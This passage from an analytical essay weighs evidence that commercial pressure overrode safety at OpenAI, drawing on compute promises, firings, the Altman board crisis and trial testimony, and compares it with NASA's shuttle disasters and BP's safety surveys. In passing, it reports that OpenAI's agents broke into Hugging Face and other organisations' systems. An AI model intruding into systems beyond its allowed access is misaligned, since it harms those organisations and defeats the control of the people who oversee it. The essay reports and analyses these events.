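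The departures were spread over eight months, which fits the aftermath of the board crisis, or gradual disillusionment, better than a reaction to one rushed product launch. At least four of the 14 left before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and Kokotajlo described the whole exodus as slow and steady.

Kokotajlo said that some of the researchers who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work. Campbell saw no such opening for herself. Both accounts can be right, because Superalignment did technical research that another research group could absorb, while it is less obvious who else at OpenAI would study whether the world was ready for AGI. A list of each closed team's projects, who took them over and with what resources would be better evidence of whether the work continued than resignation letters are.

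### The promise of 20% of computing power

Part of that list exists for Superalignment, because in July 2023 OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is computing power, mostly in the form of specialised chips, which researchers need to train or test large models.

According to Kahn, about six people familiar with the team said it never got close to this. It received far less in the company's quarterly budgets, and leaders routinely refused its requests for extra capacity. Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and Murati and others took part in the decisions. In 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, that four people who worked on or closely with the team said it had 1% to 2% of the company's computing power. One researcher said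 most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. Because the team was small, the two groups of sources may overlap, so we shouldn't count them as ten witnesses, but they had unusually good access to the facts.

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the promised 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of it in the fourth year. The two percentages are also hard to compare, because the promise covered the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, while the New Yorker's sources gave a share of the company's total, which was presumably growing. If the total had tripled by early 2024, 2% of it would equal 6% of the July 2023 amount, which is far below 20% but on schedule for 5% a year.

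On the most lenient reading of the promise, OpenAI had not yet missed a deadline when it closed the team. But more than three of the four years, which end in July 2027, remained, so most of the promised computing power would have had to go to other people doing the same work. OpenAI could still publish how much computing power it has used on the problem since 2023. Its computing power has grown so much that a fifth of what it had then should now be a fairly small share of its total.

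OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. It disputes the researchers' belief, reported by the New Yorker, that it kept the better hardware for work that made money.

This is good evidence for the third premise, that the company dropped or weakened a safety measure, if long-term research counts as one. It is weaker evidence for the fourth, that commercial pressure was the reason. The New Yorker reports that when Leike complained to Murati, she told him the commitment had never been realistic. If OpenAI never meant to deliver 20%, commercial pressure did not change its plans. Leike called the team "a pretty effective retention tool", which fits a promise made to keep researchers happy. But the commitment may have been unrealistic because products needed the chips, in which case commercial pressure was the reason from the start.

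Kahn's sources also disagree about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after the board crisis, when the team lost Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to win arguments over resources. Another said the shortage had existed from the beginning. If the five are right, internal politics explains some of the shortfall. The company's chip allocations for the quarters in which leaders refused the team's requests would distinguish between the possible explanations. If the chips went to ChatGPT while other long-term research kept its share, there would be a strong case that the company subordinated safety to its products. If every research group went short, the leaders may have had too few chips, though it would still matter how many the products used.

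None of this bears on the last two premises, because Superalignment was working on systems that did not yet exist.

### Disputed dismissals

People who are fired often suspect a reason other than the one the company gives. The first firings at OpenAI to attract attention were those of Aschenbrenner and Izmailov in 2024. OpenAI's stated reason was leaking, but it did not explain what either man had supposedly leaked. The Decoder noted a report that Aschenbrenner was an ally of Sutskever, who had just lost the fight over Altman's job.

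The gap is wider in the case of Ryan Beiermeister, the vice-president of product policy, whom OpenAI fired in January 2026 after a leave of absence. The company said it fired her because she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex. She called this "absolutely false", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*. She had also criticised a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce sexual content, and Landymore put this in the headline of *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*. Both articles rely on the same Wall Street Journal story. TechSpot reported that the dismissal was not due to any issue she had raised.

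The timing of the dismissal is weak evidence of retaliation. Altman had announced the adult mode in October, about three months earlier, but policy executives object to risky features as part of their job, so one dismissed for any reason is likely to have objected to something recently. If 95% of retaliatory dismissals of such people came within six months of an objection, and 80% of justified ones did, the timing would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 in favour of retaliation. It would help more to know whether the colleague complained before or after Beiermeister criticised the feature, and how OpenAI had handled similar complaints against executives who supported its launches.

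In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The first reports said they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The company said it had found a pattern of misconduct in how the three handled sensitive information, but gave no details (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It later said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

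Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate how its agents broke into Hugging Face. He said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. Wang said the stated reason in her case was that she had accessed an executive's e-mail. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues say that she had been given this access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and had told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by accident. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep the reasoning of advanced models visible enough for people to check. The letter says that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing anything. All three researchers deny leaking a story about OpenAI's models to The Information, a technology news site.

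ABC News wrote that the trio had accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. That accusation comes from a post by Balesni, who believes OpenAI fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". In their joint letter, the trio complain of unclear rules and a climate of fear, but do not say that the company acted for money.

Both sides could be partly right. According to the letter, OpenAI was developing its policies on the Hugging Face investigation as it went along, so Korbak could have broken a rule that nobody had clearly explained to him. A company can also enforce a real rule only against people it finds inconvenient. Even a dismissal meant as punishment could have a motive other than revenue, such as embarrassment or anger about a leak.

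It should be easy to check whether Wang made the request to the IT department and sent the messages to the executive. OpenAI's treatment of employees in other departments who shared similar material would show whether it applied the rule evenly. How OpenAI now treats METR will also be evidence. Altman had promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and the three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to back out. If OpenAI cuts METR off, their suspicions will be considerably more plausible. But if METR gets the promised access and keeps publishing unwelcome findings, it will be harder to believe that OpenAI fired Korbak for helping METR.

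## Board conflicts: the dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman nearly three years before the company dismissed Korbak and his colleagues. People who think OpenAI gave up safety for growth often treat Altman's dismissal as their best evidence, because directors have more authority than any researcher and can ask to see almost anything.

On Friday 17 November 2023, four directors removed Altman as chief executive. They were Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. They put Murati in charge, but on Sunday they replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video site Twitch. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 750 employees threatened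 to go. By Tuesday the board had agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined.

### Privileged access and great cost

The argument from the dismissal is that the directors must have seen OpenAI sacrifice safety, because they had privileged access to the company and acted even though doing so greatly harmed both them and OpenAI.

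The directors' main complaint undermines the claim about access. Toner testified that she was "used to the board not being informed about things", according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*. She and Shivon Zilis, who left the board in 2023, both testified that OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling the directors. The Daily Journal reports that the board learned of the launch from social media. According to Business Insider's account, reproduced in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, Toner heard about it when an employee asked another director whether the board knew. Directors who learned of their company's most important product this way were badly placed to see whether it had gone through its tests. They could see very well how Altman treated the board, and most of their complaints were about that.

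Much of the rest came from two executives. The directors asked Sutskever for screenshots to support his criticisms of Altman, and he sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces part of his sworn testimony from October 2025, in which he said that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. The memo also claimed that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever said it "didn't occur" to him to check with Lightcap or with several other people the memo named.

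The four votes against Altman were therefore not based on four independent observations. The directors also spoke to Murati themselves, which gave them her account firsthand but did not add another source.

The disruption caused by the dismissal is weaker evidence of the directors' conviction than it appears, because a sacrifice shows conviction only if the person expects to make it. OpenAI's later review found that the directors had not anticipated destabilising the company, and Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Directors need less of a reason to make what they think is an ordinary change of management than to do something they know may destroy the company.

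The directors' behaviour over the weekend is better evidence of conviction, because they stood by the decision on Sunday, when they could already see its consequences. Sutskever recalled that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that its destruction would be consistent with its mission. She clearly meant what she said about Altman, but her resolve doesn't show what he had done.

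The directors did not publicly give safety as their reason. In its announcement, the board said that Altman's lack of candour was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes a second statement from that Sunday, in which the board said that Altman's lack of transparency had "undermined the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". When Shear took over, he wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

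Companies often keep dismissal statements vague on legal advice, so the board's mention of only candour isn't conclusive. Suppose a board that had seen its chief executive trade safety for revenue would mention only candour 40% of the time, while a board that had only stopped believing him would do so 90% of the time. The statement would then be 2.25 times as likely if the board had only lost trust in him.

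Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, which also suggests that the release of GPT-4 Turbo did not provoke it. OpenAI had announced the model, whose safety review was in dispute, less than two weeks before the dismissal. Sutskever had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which became true after several directors left for unrelated reasons.

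Safety still mattered to the directors in a broader sense. During the weekend, Murati texted Altman that they did not want his "hand on agi". According to Sutskever, the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He was very unhappy about the idea and recalled that Toner supported it most. He did not know which side had proposed it, and the talks soon ended over practical obstacles.

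OpenAI's lawyer asked about Toner's connections to people close to Anthropic, presumably to suggest that she favored a rival. Toner may also have had a personal motive. In October 2023 she co-wrote a paper that discussed criticism of OpenAI's safeguards, and Sutskever remembered it as praising Anthropic. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported her leaving. But a director who believed that only a trustworthy person should control AGI might have welcomed the merger without any such motive. The episode is evidence about whom the directors wanted in charge, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI had dropped a safety measure.

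### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023 a committee of Taylor and Summers chose the law firm WilmerHale to investigate (OpenAI, 2023). The lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings but not the report (OODA Loop, 2024).

In its summary, OpenAI wrote that the board's decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", nor out of concerns about the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors or customers. OpenAI attributed the decision to a loss of trust between the board and Altman. This is the most direct evidence against treating the dismissal as a protest about safety. It is stronger evidence than Shear's denial, because Shear had only just arrived, while the lawyers had months to review a large collection of documents.

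The board's statements, Shear's denial and WilmerHale's conclusion all rest largely on what the directors said about their own reasons, so they are not independent. That matters less than it would for a claim about testing, because people usually know why they voted for something.

OpenAI's interest in the result is a bigger problem. It had rehired Altman, and it needed to assure customers and regulators that the crisis had nothing to do with dangerous products. The new directors, who in Campbell's view lacked the safety experience of those they replaced, supervised the review. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but that he had been too far removed from the investigation to judge it. Without the full report, outsiders can't check how the lawyers reached their conclusion or whether they qualified it.

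WilmerHale found that the board's original statement "accurately recounted" its reasons for dismissing Altman, which means that the directors believed he had misled them. The firm also criticised them for acting quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. It concluded that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This is weaker than finding that his conduct could not justify removal, so saying that WilmerHale cleared him overstates the result.

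The summary also explains only why the board dismissed Altman, while critics care about the broader question of whether commercial pressure overrode safety. OpenAI could have weakened a safety measure for commercial reasons without the directors noticing, or the directors could have noticed but dismissed Altman for other reasons.

D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman, but less than four months later he was on the board when it announced that it had "unanimously concluded" that Altman was the right leader. By then he had read Sutskever's memo and knew WilmerHale's findings. His later agreement would be rather surprising if he had voted for the dismissal because he saw Altman sacrifice safety. However, he may have decided that OpenAI would be even worse off without Altman.

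### Testimony under oath

Musk's lawsuit produced much fuller accounts of Altman's conduct, and lawyers for both sides could question the witnesses. But Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman was dishonest, so they had a reason to choose witnesses and recorded passages that made him look bad.

Toner testified that Altman did not give the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products. One of her examples was his assurance that GPT-4 Turbo did not need a safety review. She had made similar complaints publicly in May 2024, so she did not develop them for the trial. But safety was only part of her case against him. She also cited his resistance to oversight, his manipulation of board processes and what his executives had said about his management. She said there was "no one single cause" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest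 and trustworthy businessperson’*).

Her testimony does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's summary, since a director can be alarmed that the chief executive misled her about a safety review without thinking the model was dangerous. But someone who read only the summary would not have guessed that the directors' complaints included false assurances about safety.

McCauley gave a similar account. Piedmont Exedra reports that she had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" and that the board was hearing that others at the company had begun to copy Altman's dishonesty.

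Murati is the most important of these witnesses because she knew first-hand what the others had partly learned from her. According to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), she testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a model to skip the Deployment Safety Board, and that this was not true. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been candid with her by autumn 2023, she answered "Not always".

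Yet Murati, the executive who knew most about the false assurance, also testified that her concern was "Sam creating chaos", not safety. (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports, apparently by mistake, that she blamed Musk for the chaos.) She said that Altman told different people different things and had trouble making controversial decisions.

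Murati now runs a competing AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, and could gain if people distrusted OpenAI on safety, which makes her denial that OpenAI sacrificed safety more believable. But she was OpenAI's chief technology officer when it released the models, so admitting this would have reflected badly on her too.

Murati was also critical of the board. She wanted Altman to remain chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. She was also the first to sign the employees' letter. Toner testified that Murati had been "remarkably passive" and had not told her team how much her own complaints had influenced the board. But Murati could consistently believe that Altman was dishonest and that dismissing him so abruptly would wreck the company, so she didn't retract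 what she had said about him by supporting his return. The same is true of Sutskever, who testified that he signed the letter to keep OpenAI from being destroyed.

On 30 September 2022, Murati wrote Altman a list of complaints about how he ran the company. It is more informative about commercial pressure than any of the testimony. Field reports that she described OpenAI's approach as "do-everything and do it fast". She wrote that its most-cited target was $100 million in revenue, and that Altman did not mind how the company reached it. She wrote the list two months before ChatGPT came out and more than a year before the dismissal, so hindsight about either can't have influenced it. The list is good evidence for the first two premises, that pressure existed and that leaders responded to it. However, the passages that Field quotes are about constantly changing priorities and neglect of what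 users wanted. Murati does not describe a safety measure that OpenAI gave up to reach the target.

Sutskever confirmed at the trial that he had written the memo. In his deposition, though, he conceded that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the Deployment Safety Board, or whether Altman had wanted it to, although he had thought he knew at the time. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but had not learned any facts that changed his view.

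Sutskever had first-hand knowledge of some episodes. For example, he said Altman had lied by telling him and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. This could have been deliberate deception or the habit Murati described of telling people what they wanted to hear. Sutskever owns a stake in OpenAI that has grown in value since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Both gave him reason to go easy on the company, which makes his accusation against its chief executive more credible. But he also founded a competitor, Safe Superintelligence.

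Zilis had the closest ties to Musk. She works for his company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. Her complaint about the ChatGPT launch is still credible because Toner made it too. Her concern about a proposed deal with Helion, a nuclear fusion company, is weaker evidence of dishonesty because Altman and Brockman disclosed their investments in Helion to the board and did not vote on the deal.

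Altman rejected the other witnesses' description of him, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Almost any chief executive would say this, and Altman had a strong incentive to, since Musk was asking the court to remove him from OpenAI's leadership.

Altman's criticism of Musk was more substantial. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports his testimony that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it. OpenAI also argued that the lawsuit was an attempt to damage a competitor. These motives may well explain why Musk sued, but not why Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Murati all described Altman as less than honest. Two of the four had joined the campaign to bring him back, and Sutskever wrote his memo before the lawsuit. Their accounts overlap, but each person also described separate episodes they had experienced directly. Together,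 the accounts are strong evidence that Altman was not always candid with his board and executives.

### Why a misinformed board matters

A lack of candour is a safety problem even if no product fails. Outside directors depend on executives to tell them what the company is about to release, what its tests found and whether anyone objected. McCauley testified that she had thought OpenAI's nonprofit was "structured to resist pressure from investors", but that structure worked only if its leaders kept the board informed. Altman testified that the founders did not want any one person to control AGI. The board was the body that could stop him, but it could not block a decision it had not heard about.

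Suppose a chief executive falsely tells the board that the lawyers have approved releasing ten models without a safety review. All ten turn out to be harmless, and the reviews might have found nothing. The directors have still lost ten chances to ask whether a review was necessary, and they will not know to ask when an eleventh model is dangerous.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, made much the same point at the trial. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer said that a board could not accept this even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and he did not testify that the assumed facts were true. His reasoning is still sound, because directors have to judge a chief executive's honesty before they know how a release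 will turn out.

However, misleading a board is different from letting commercial pressure override safety. A chief executive could truthfully tell the directors that a rival is about to launch and that a necessary test would cause a delay. If they vote to cancel the test, commercial pressure has overridden safety without anyone being misled. A chief executive could also lie to the board to avoid an argument or win a power struggle while the company carries out every test it planned.

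Informed oversight is arguably itself a safety measure, especially at OpenAI, whose board had the job of putting the mission ahead of investors' returns. On that view, misleading the board would satisfy the third premise, that the company dropped or weakened a safety measure. The fourth premise, that commercial pressure was the reason, would still have to be shown. Altman may have kept quiet about ChatGPT because he wanted to launch quickly, or because OpenAI regarded it as a minor research preview. Sutskever and Murati described similar behaviour in disputes about staff and management, where there was no product to launch. That looks more like a general habit than a response to commercial pressure.

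The testimony should still make it somewhat more probable that commercial pressure overrode safety, because leaders who override safety have more to hide. If 60% of such leaders mislead their boards, compared with 30% of other leaders, the likelihood ratio is 2, and a 20% probability rises to 33%. The testimony also makes Altman's assurances weaker evidence. If he says that a cancelled test was unnecessary, outsiders now have more reason to ask for the records.

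### The verdict

On 18 May 2026, the jury in Musk v. Altman found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and did not decide any of this. The jury was advisory, so its finding did not bind the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. She agreed with it, saying that there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding", and closed the case. The Ringer (2026) reports that Musk's two claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, had time limits of two and three years. The jurors answered only questions about these limits on the verdict form, according to The Decoder (2026).

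The court therefore made no finding on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, whether Altman had misled the board or whether the company had sacrificed safety. Musk wrote afterwards that there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. The verdict supports neither his claim nor the claim that the court cleared them. It also doesn't make the witnesses any more or less believable, because a lawsuit can be late whether or not the accusations are true.

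That same day, Musk's lawyer promised an appeal. On 19 May Musk confirmed that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the verdict a "calendar technicality". No appeal ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Weighs in on a Possible Appeal by Elon Musk*, thinks it is unclear whether the courts will ever consider the substance of the case. Musk would first have to overturn the finding that he sued too late.

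## Organisational culture and how it is measured

The testimony in Musk v. Altman was mostly about how one chief executive treated the people around him. Leike had complained more broadly about OpenAI's safety culture, and Robinson has since called the company's culture broken. These charges are hard to test. A 2006 NASA history volume quotes the scholar La Porte calling organisational culture a "slippery concept".

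Safety culture matters most when no rule settles what to do. Suppose an engineer notices an odd test result the evening before a launch, and no company procedure covers it. Whether she reports it will depend on what happened to the last person who delayed a launch, and on what her colleagues would think of her if she kept quiet.

A company's stated policy is poor evidence of how it will behave. In 1999 BP's chief executive, John Browne, committed the oil company to "no accidents, no harm to people, and no damage to the environment". In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. Many of the refinery's workers later told the Baker panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) that profit came before safety.

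Staff morale is also different from safety culture, although the two often decline together. A cheerful team that trusts its managers can be careless because nobody expects anything to go wrong. The staff letter demanding Altman's return, for example, is very weak evidence of how OpenAI's employees handled worrying test results.

An organisation's culture is distinct from its leader's character. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of the space shuttle, describes organisational culture as a force that can persist when key people move on. Altman's lack of candour is therefore evidence about OpenAI's culture only to the extent that it affected how others behaved. McCauley's testimony that people had begun to copy him is more relevant to the culture than what she said about Altman himself.

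### The Challenger launch

The best-studied claim that an organisation gave up safety under pressure is about the space shuttle Challenger. It broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The shuttle broke apart because hot gas leaked past the O-rings, rubber seals between the segments of the booster rockets. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F. Thiokol's managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle took off at 36°F.

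Most people concluded from the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Challenger disaster, that NASA's managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to their schedule. If that were true, all six premises would hold, from pressure on the organisation to the deaths of the crew.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan chose to study the Challenger launch decision because it looked like typical misconduct. She changed her mind after reading the National Archives records behind the commission's report. She examined the three most controversial alleged rule violations and found that each was "completely in accordance with NASA rules", as she says in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. The commission had taken NASA's waivers to mean that managers were recklessly ignoring requirements, but a waiver was a formal procedure. The accepted account could be true only if managers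 had broken rules, so it failed this hoop test.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced how NASA came to accept more O-ring damage over the years. The booster's designers had not expected any erosion of the O-rings. When hot gas first damaged one, engineers analysed the damage, concluded that the joint could tolerate it and recommended flying again. After that, NASA treated similar damage as normal, and each safe return seemed to justify the next flight, even as the damage got worse. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

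In January 1985, after a shuttle had stood on the launch pad through three unusually cold nights, gas got past the first O-ring and reached the backup. Engineers realised they needed data on how cold affected the seals, but put off collecting it because such cold seemed unlikely to return. In the month before Challenger's last flight, NASA removed the joint from its list of open problems. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers objected to launching in the cold, but they did not have the test data to make their case.

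An AI developer could drift in the same way. Suppose it requires its models to refuse 99% of requests for help with weapons. A model that refuses 98% gets an exception after careful analysis, and nothing bad happens. The next model refuses 97%, which is only slightly worse than the last. After five launches the company is releasing models it would once have held back, although every release followed the procedure and nobody remembers deciding to lower the standard.

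Pressure still explains part of what happened at NASA. Frequent launches were part of its original bargain with the White House, and its budget was tight. Launches continued while engineers worked on a permanent repair of the joint. But the Columbia board found that NASA stopped flying, sometimes for months, when it judged a problem serious, as it did with faulty wiring. Managers therefore cared about more than the schedule, which seems to have mattered mostly by making them less likely to judge a problem serious. Vaughan told Times Higher Education, in *Risk in the rules*, that outside pressures "trickle down" through an organisation in subtle ways.

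This is compatible with the subordination claim. Without a schedule to keep, NASA might well have waited for the repair. If so, pressure cost the crew their lives although no manager knowingly chose the schedule over safety. (The pressure on NASA came from politicians and budgets, but investors and rivals could have the same effect on a company.)

### Objections to Vaughan, and the second accident

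One objection to Vaughan's account is that it overstates how widely people believed the joint was safe. In her book, quoted by Times Higher Education, she writes that engineers and managers "together developed a definition of the situation" that let them carry on. But the Columbia board noted that some engineers disagreed in the months before the launch, and that the booster engineers documented their growing concern. On the night before the launch, managers had to overrule engineers, which they would not have needed to do if everyone had thought the joint was safe.

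Another objection is that following the rules is a weak defence for people who help to write and interpret them. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, compared the launches to Russian roulette. The Columbia board replied that someone playing Russian roulette knows the next shot might kill, which is not how NASA's staff saw the risk at the time. But the board also wrote that "NASA was cutting corners" and that individuals remain accountable for their actions. Vaughan has strong evidence against deliberate rule-breaking over several years, but weaker evidence on whether pressure decided the argument on the final night.

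Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in 2003, killing another crew of seven, because insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles many times before, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. After an unusually large piece struck part of a booster in October 2002, managers allowed the next launch to go ahead before a solution was due, then postponed the deadline until after Columbia's flight. The accident investigation board attributed part of this haste to launch to an "artificial requirement" to deliver a section of the International Space Station by a certain date. It concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

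Vaughan took part in the board's investigation, so its agreement with her is not independent corroboration. The second accident is stronger evidence for her account. NASA changed its administrators and reorganised its safety offices in the 17 years between the accidents, so a lasting culture explains the repeated pattern much more easily than a few bad managers in 1986.

Growing concern about the O-rings had left a paper trail, but the board found no similar trail for the foam. By 2003 the belief that foam was harmless had become so familiar that few people wrote warnings about it. A lack of worried e-mails in a company's files is therefore not enough to show that a product is safe, because people may have stopped noticing the danger.

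NASA described its culture to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board as one in which any employee could stop an operation at "the mere glimmer of a problem". The board found that this description did not reflect reality.

### Surveys, interviews, near misses and audits

Researchers usually measure safety climate, which is what employees believe about their organisation's safety policies, procedures and practices. This is the part of a culture that a questionnaire can measure. The Baker panel's review of BP's five American refineries illustrates both how to measure it well and how much doubt remains afterwards.

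In May 2006 the panel asked employees and contractors how far they agreed with 65 statements. Of 10,298 people, 7,451 (72%) took part. Their answers were anonymous, and the panel promised not to publish results for any group of fewer than 15 people. The table shows the percentage of unfavourable answers to three of the statements.

| Group | Texas City: safety comes second to production | Texas City: workers don't bother to report minor incidents | Toledo: pressure leads to cutting corners |
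|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors | 46% | 61% | 36% |
| Maintenance technicians | 37% | 56% | 44% |
| Operators | 33% | 47% | 49% |
| Health, safety, security and environment staff | 15% | 36% | 16% |
| Engineers | 11% | 31% | 27% |
| Operations managers | 7% | 29% | 14% |

(At Toledo, fewer than 25 technicians and fewer than 25 safety staff answered, so those two figures are less reliable.)

The people closest to the equipment were far more worried than the managers. Asking only Texas City's operations managers whether production came first would have suggested that the refinery hardly had a problem. But managers did not always give the more favourable answer. Of the maintenance managers, 61% thought that workers sometimes worked around safety concerns instead of reporting them, the highest share of any group at the refinery.

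Interviews can show why people answered a survey as they did. The panel and its staff interviewed more than 700 people. Hourly workers spoke without a BP lawyer present, but a lawyer attended the interviews with senior refinery managers, who may have been more guarded as a result. At Toledo, workers said that budget limits left equipment unrepaired. Many managers said the workers were wrong and that maintenance budgets had risen every year since 2002. Maintenance records might settle that disagreement, but a survey cannot.

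Near-miss reports describe incidents that could have caused harm but didn't. They are hard to interpret because a refinery with few reports may be safe, or its workers may not bother to write them. In the survey, 47% of Texas City's operators said that workers there didn't bother. A rising number of reports can be a good sign, as with complaints to a company hotline, because it may mean that workers are more willing to report problems.

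Audits compare what people do with what the procedures require. The panel wanted to know whether BP's safety systems were more than "paper systems", so it sent technical consultants to inspect equipment and records. At the Whiting refinery, the consultants found pressure building up between safety valves and the disks beneath them, which they considered an imminent hazard. Operators had recorded too much pressure at seven of the eight valves in their quarterly logs for the previous two years, but nobody had fixed the problem. A questionnaire would probably have missed this normalization of deviance.

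BP mistakenly took its improving rate of personal injuries, such as slips and falls, as a sign that it was also controlling the risk of explosions. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it took a drop in offensive replies from its chatbot as a sign that its tests for dangerous capabilities were adequate.

The panel acknowledged the survey's limits. No other company had used the same questionnaire and BP's staff had not answered it before, so the panel could not tell whether BP was worse than its competitors or whether it was improving. The survey also recorded perceptions, and some respondents may have had no first-hand knowledge of what they were rating. The US Chemical Safety Board, which had called for the review, described the panel's work as "thorough, independent, and credible", although BP paid for it (Merritt, *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt*).

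### Does a bad score predict accidents?

Researchers have struggled to link such surveys to real safety. Cooper and Phillips (2004), in *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship*, wrote that people in their field had spent 25 years looking for convincing evidence of a link. The clearest evidence on whether one exists comes from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies.

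Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, separated studies that measured climate before counting injuries from studies that counted injuries first. Across 11 samples of work groups or sites, the correlation between safety climate and later injuries was −0.24. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and −1 would mean that a better climate always went with fewer injuries.) Across 10 samples, the correlation between injuries and the climate reported afterwards was −0.29.

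A correlation of −0.24 is real but modest, with differences in climate accounting for about 6% of the variation in injuries. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 58 of every 100 workplaces with a worse climate than the typical one would later have more injuries than the typical one, compared with about 42 of every 100 with a better climate. The relationship also varied so much between studies that it may be absent in some workplaces.

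The second correlation, −0.29, suggests that the timing of a survey can affect its results. Employees who have just seen a colleague hurt will probably think worse of their employer's safety practices, even if those practices have not changed. Beus and colleagues concluded that injuries predict climate better than climate predicts injuries, but the ranges of uncertainty for the two correlations overlap almost completely, and an earlier meta-analysis by Clarke found the opposite order (−0.33 for predicting later injuries and −0.22 for the reverse). It is safer to conclude that each predicts the other. In *Leading and lagging*, Payne (2010) argues that a climate survey can and should reflect past accidents as well as predict future ones.

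A survey taken after an accident may not show what the culture was like before it. The Baker panel surveyed Texas City 14 months after the explosion, so the disaster itself may have caused some of the bad answers. The improvements BP made during the refinery's restart could have had the opposite effect. A survey of OpenAI's staff today would have the same problem, because they know that the company's models broke into other organisations' systems.

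Older records avoid the problem of hindsight. In 2002, BP's assessors wrote that Texas City often thrived on "train wrecks" instead of careful planning. In January 2005, two months before the explosion, consultants reported worries about the condition of the equipment and unclear responsibility for safety. The refinery's 2005 safety plan listed among its key risks that someone would be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months. Hindsight cannot have influenced the first two records, so they are much better evidence of the culture before the accident than the panel's survey.

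Safety climate surveys also become less predictive over time. Beus and colleagues found that the longer the period over which researchers counted injuries, the weaker the link with the earlier climate. Bergman, Payne and colleagues (2014), in *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment*, studied a multinational chemical manufacturer to find out when such a survey stops being useful. If an AI developer doubles its staff in a year, last year's survey may no longer describe the company well.

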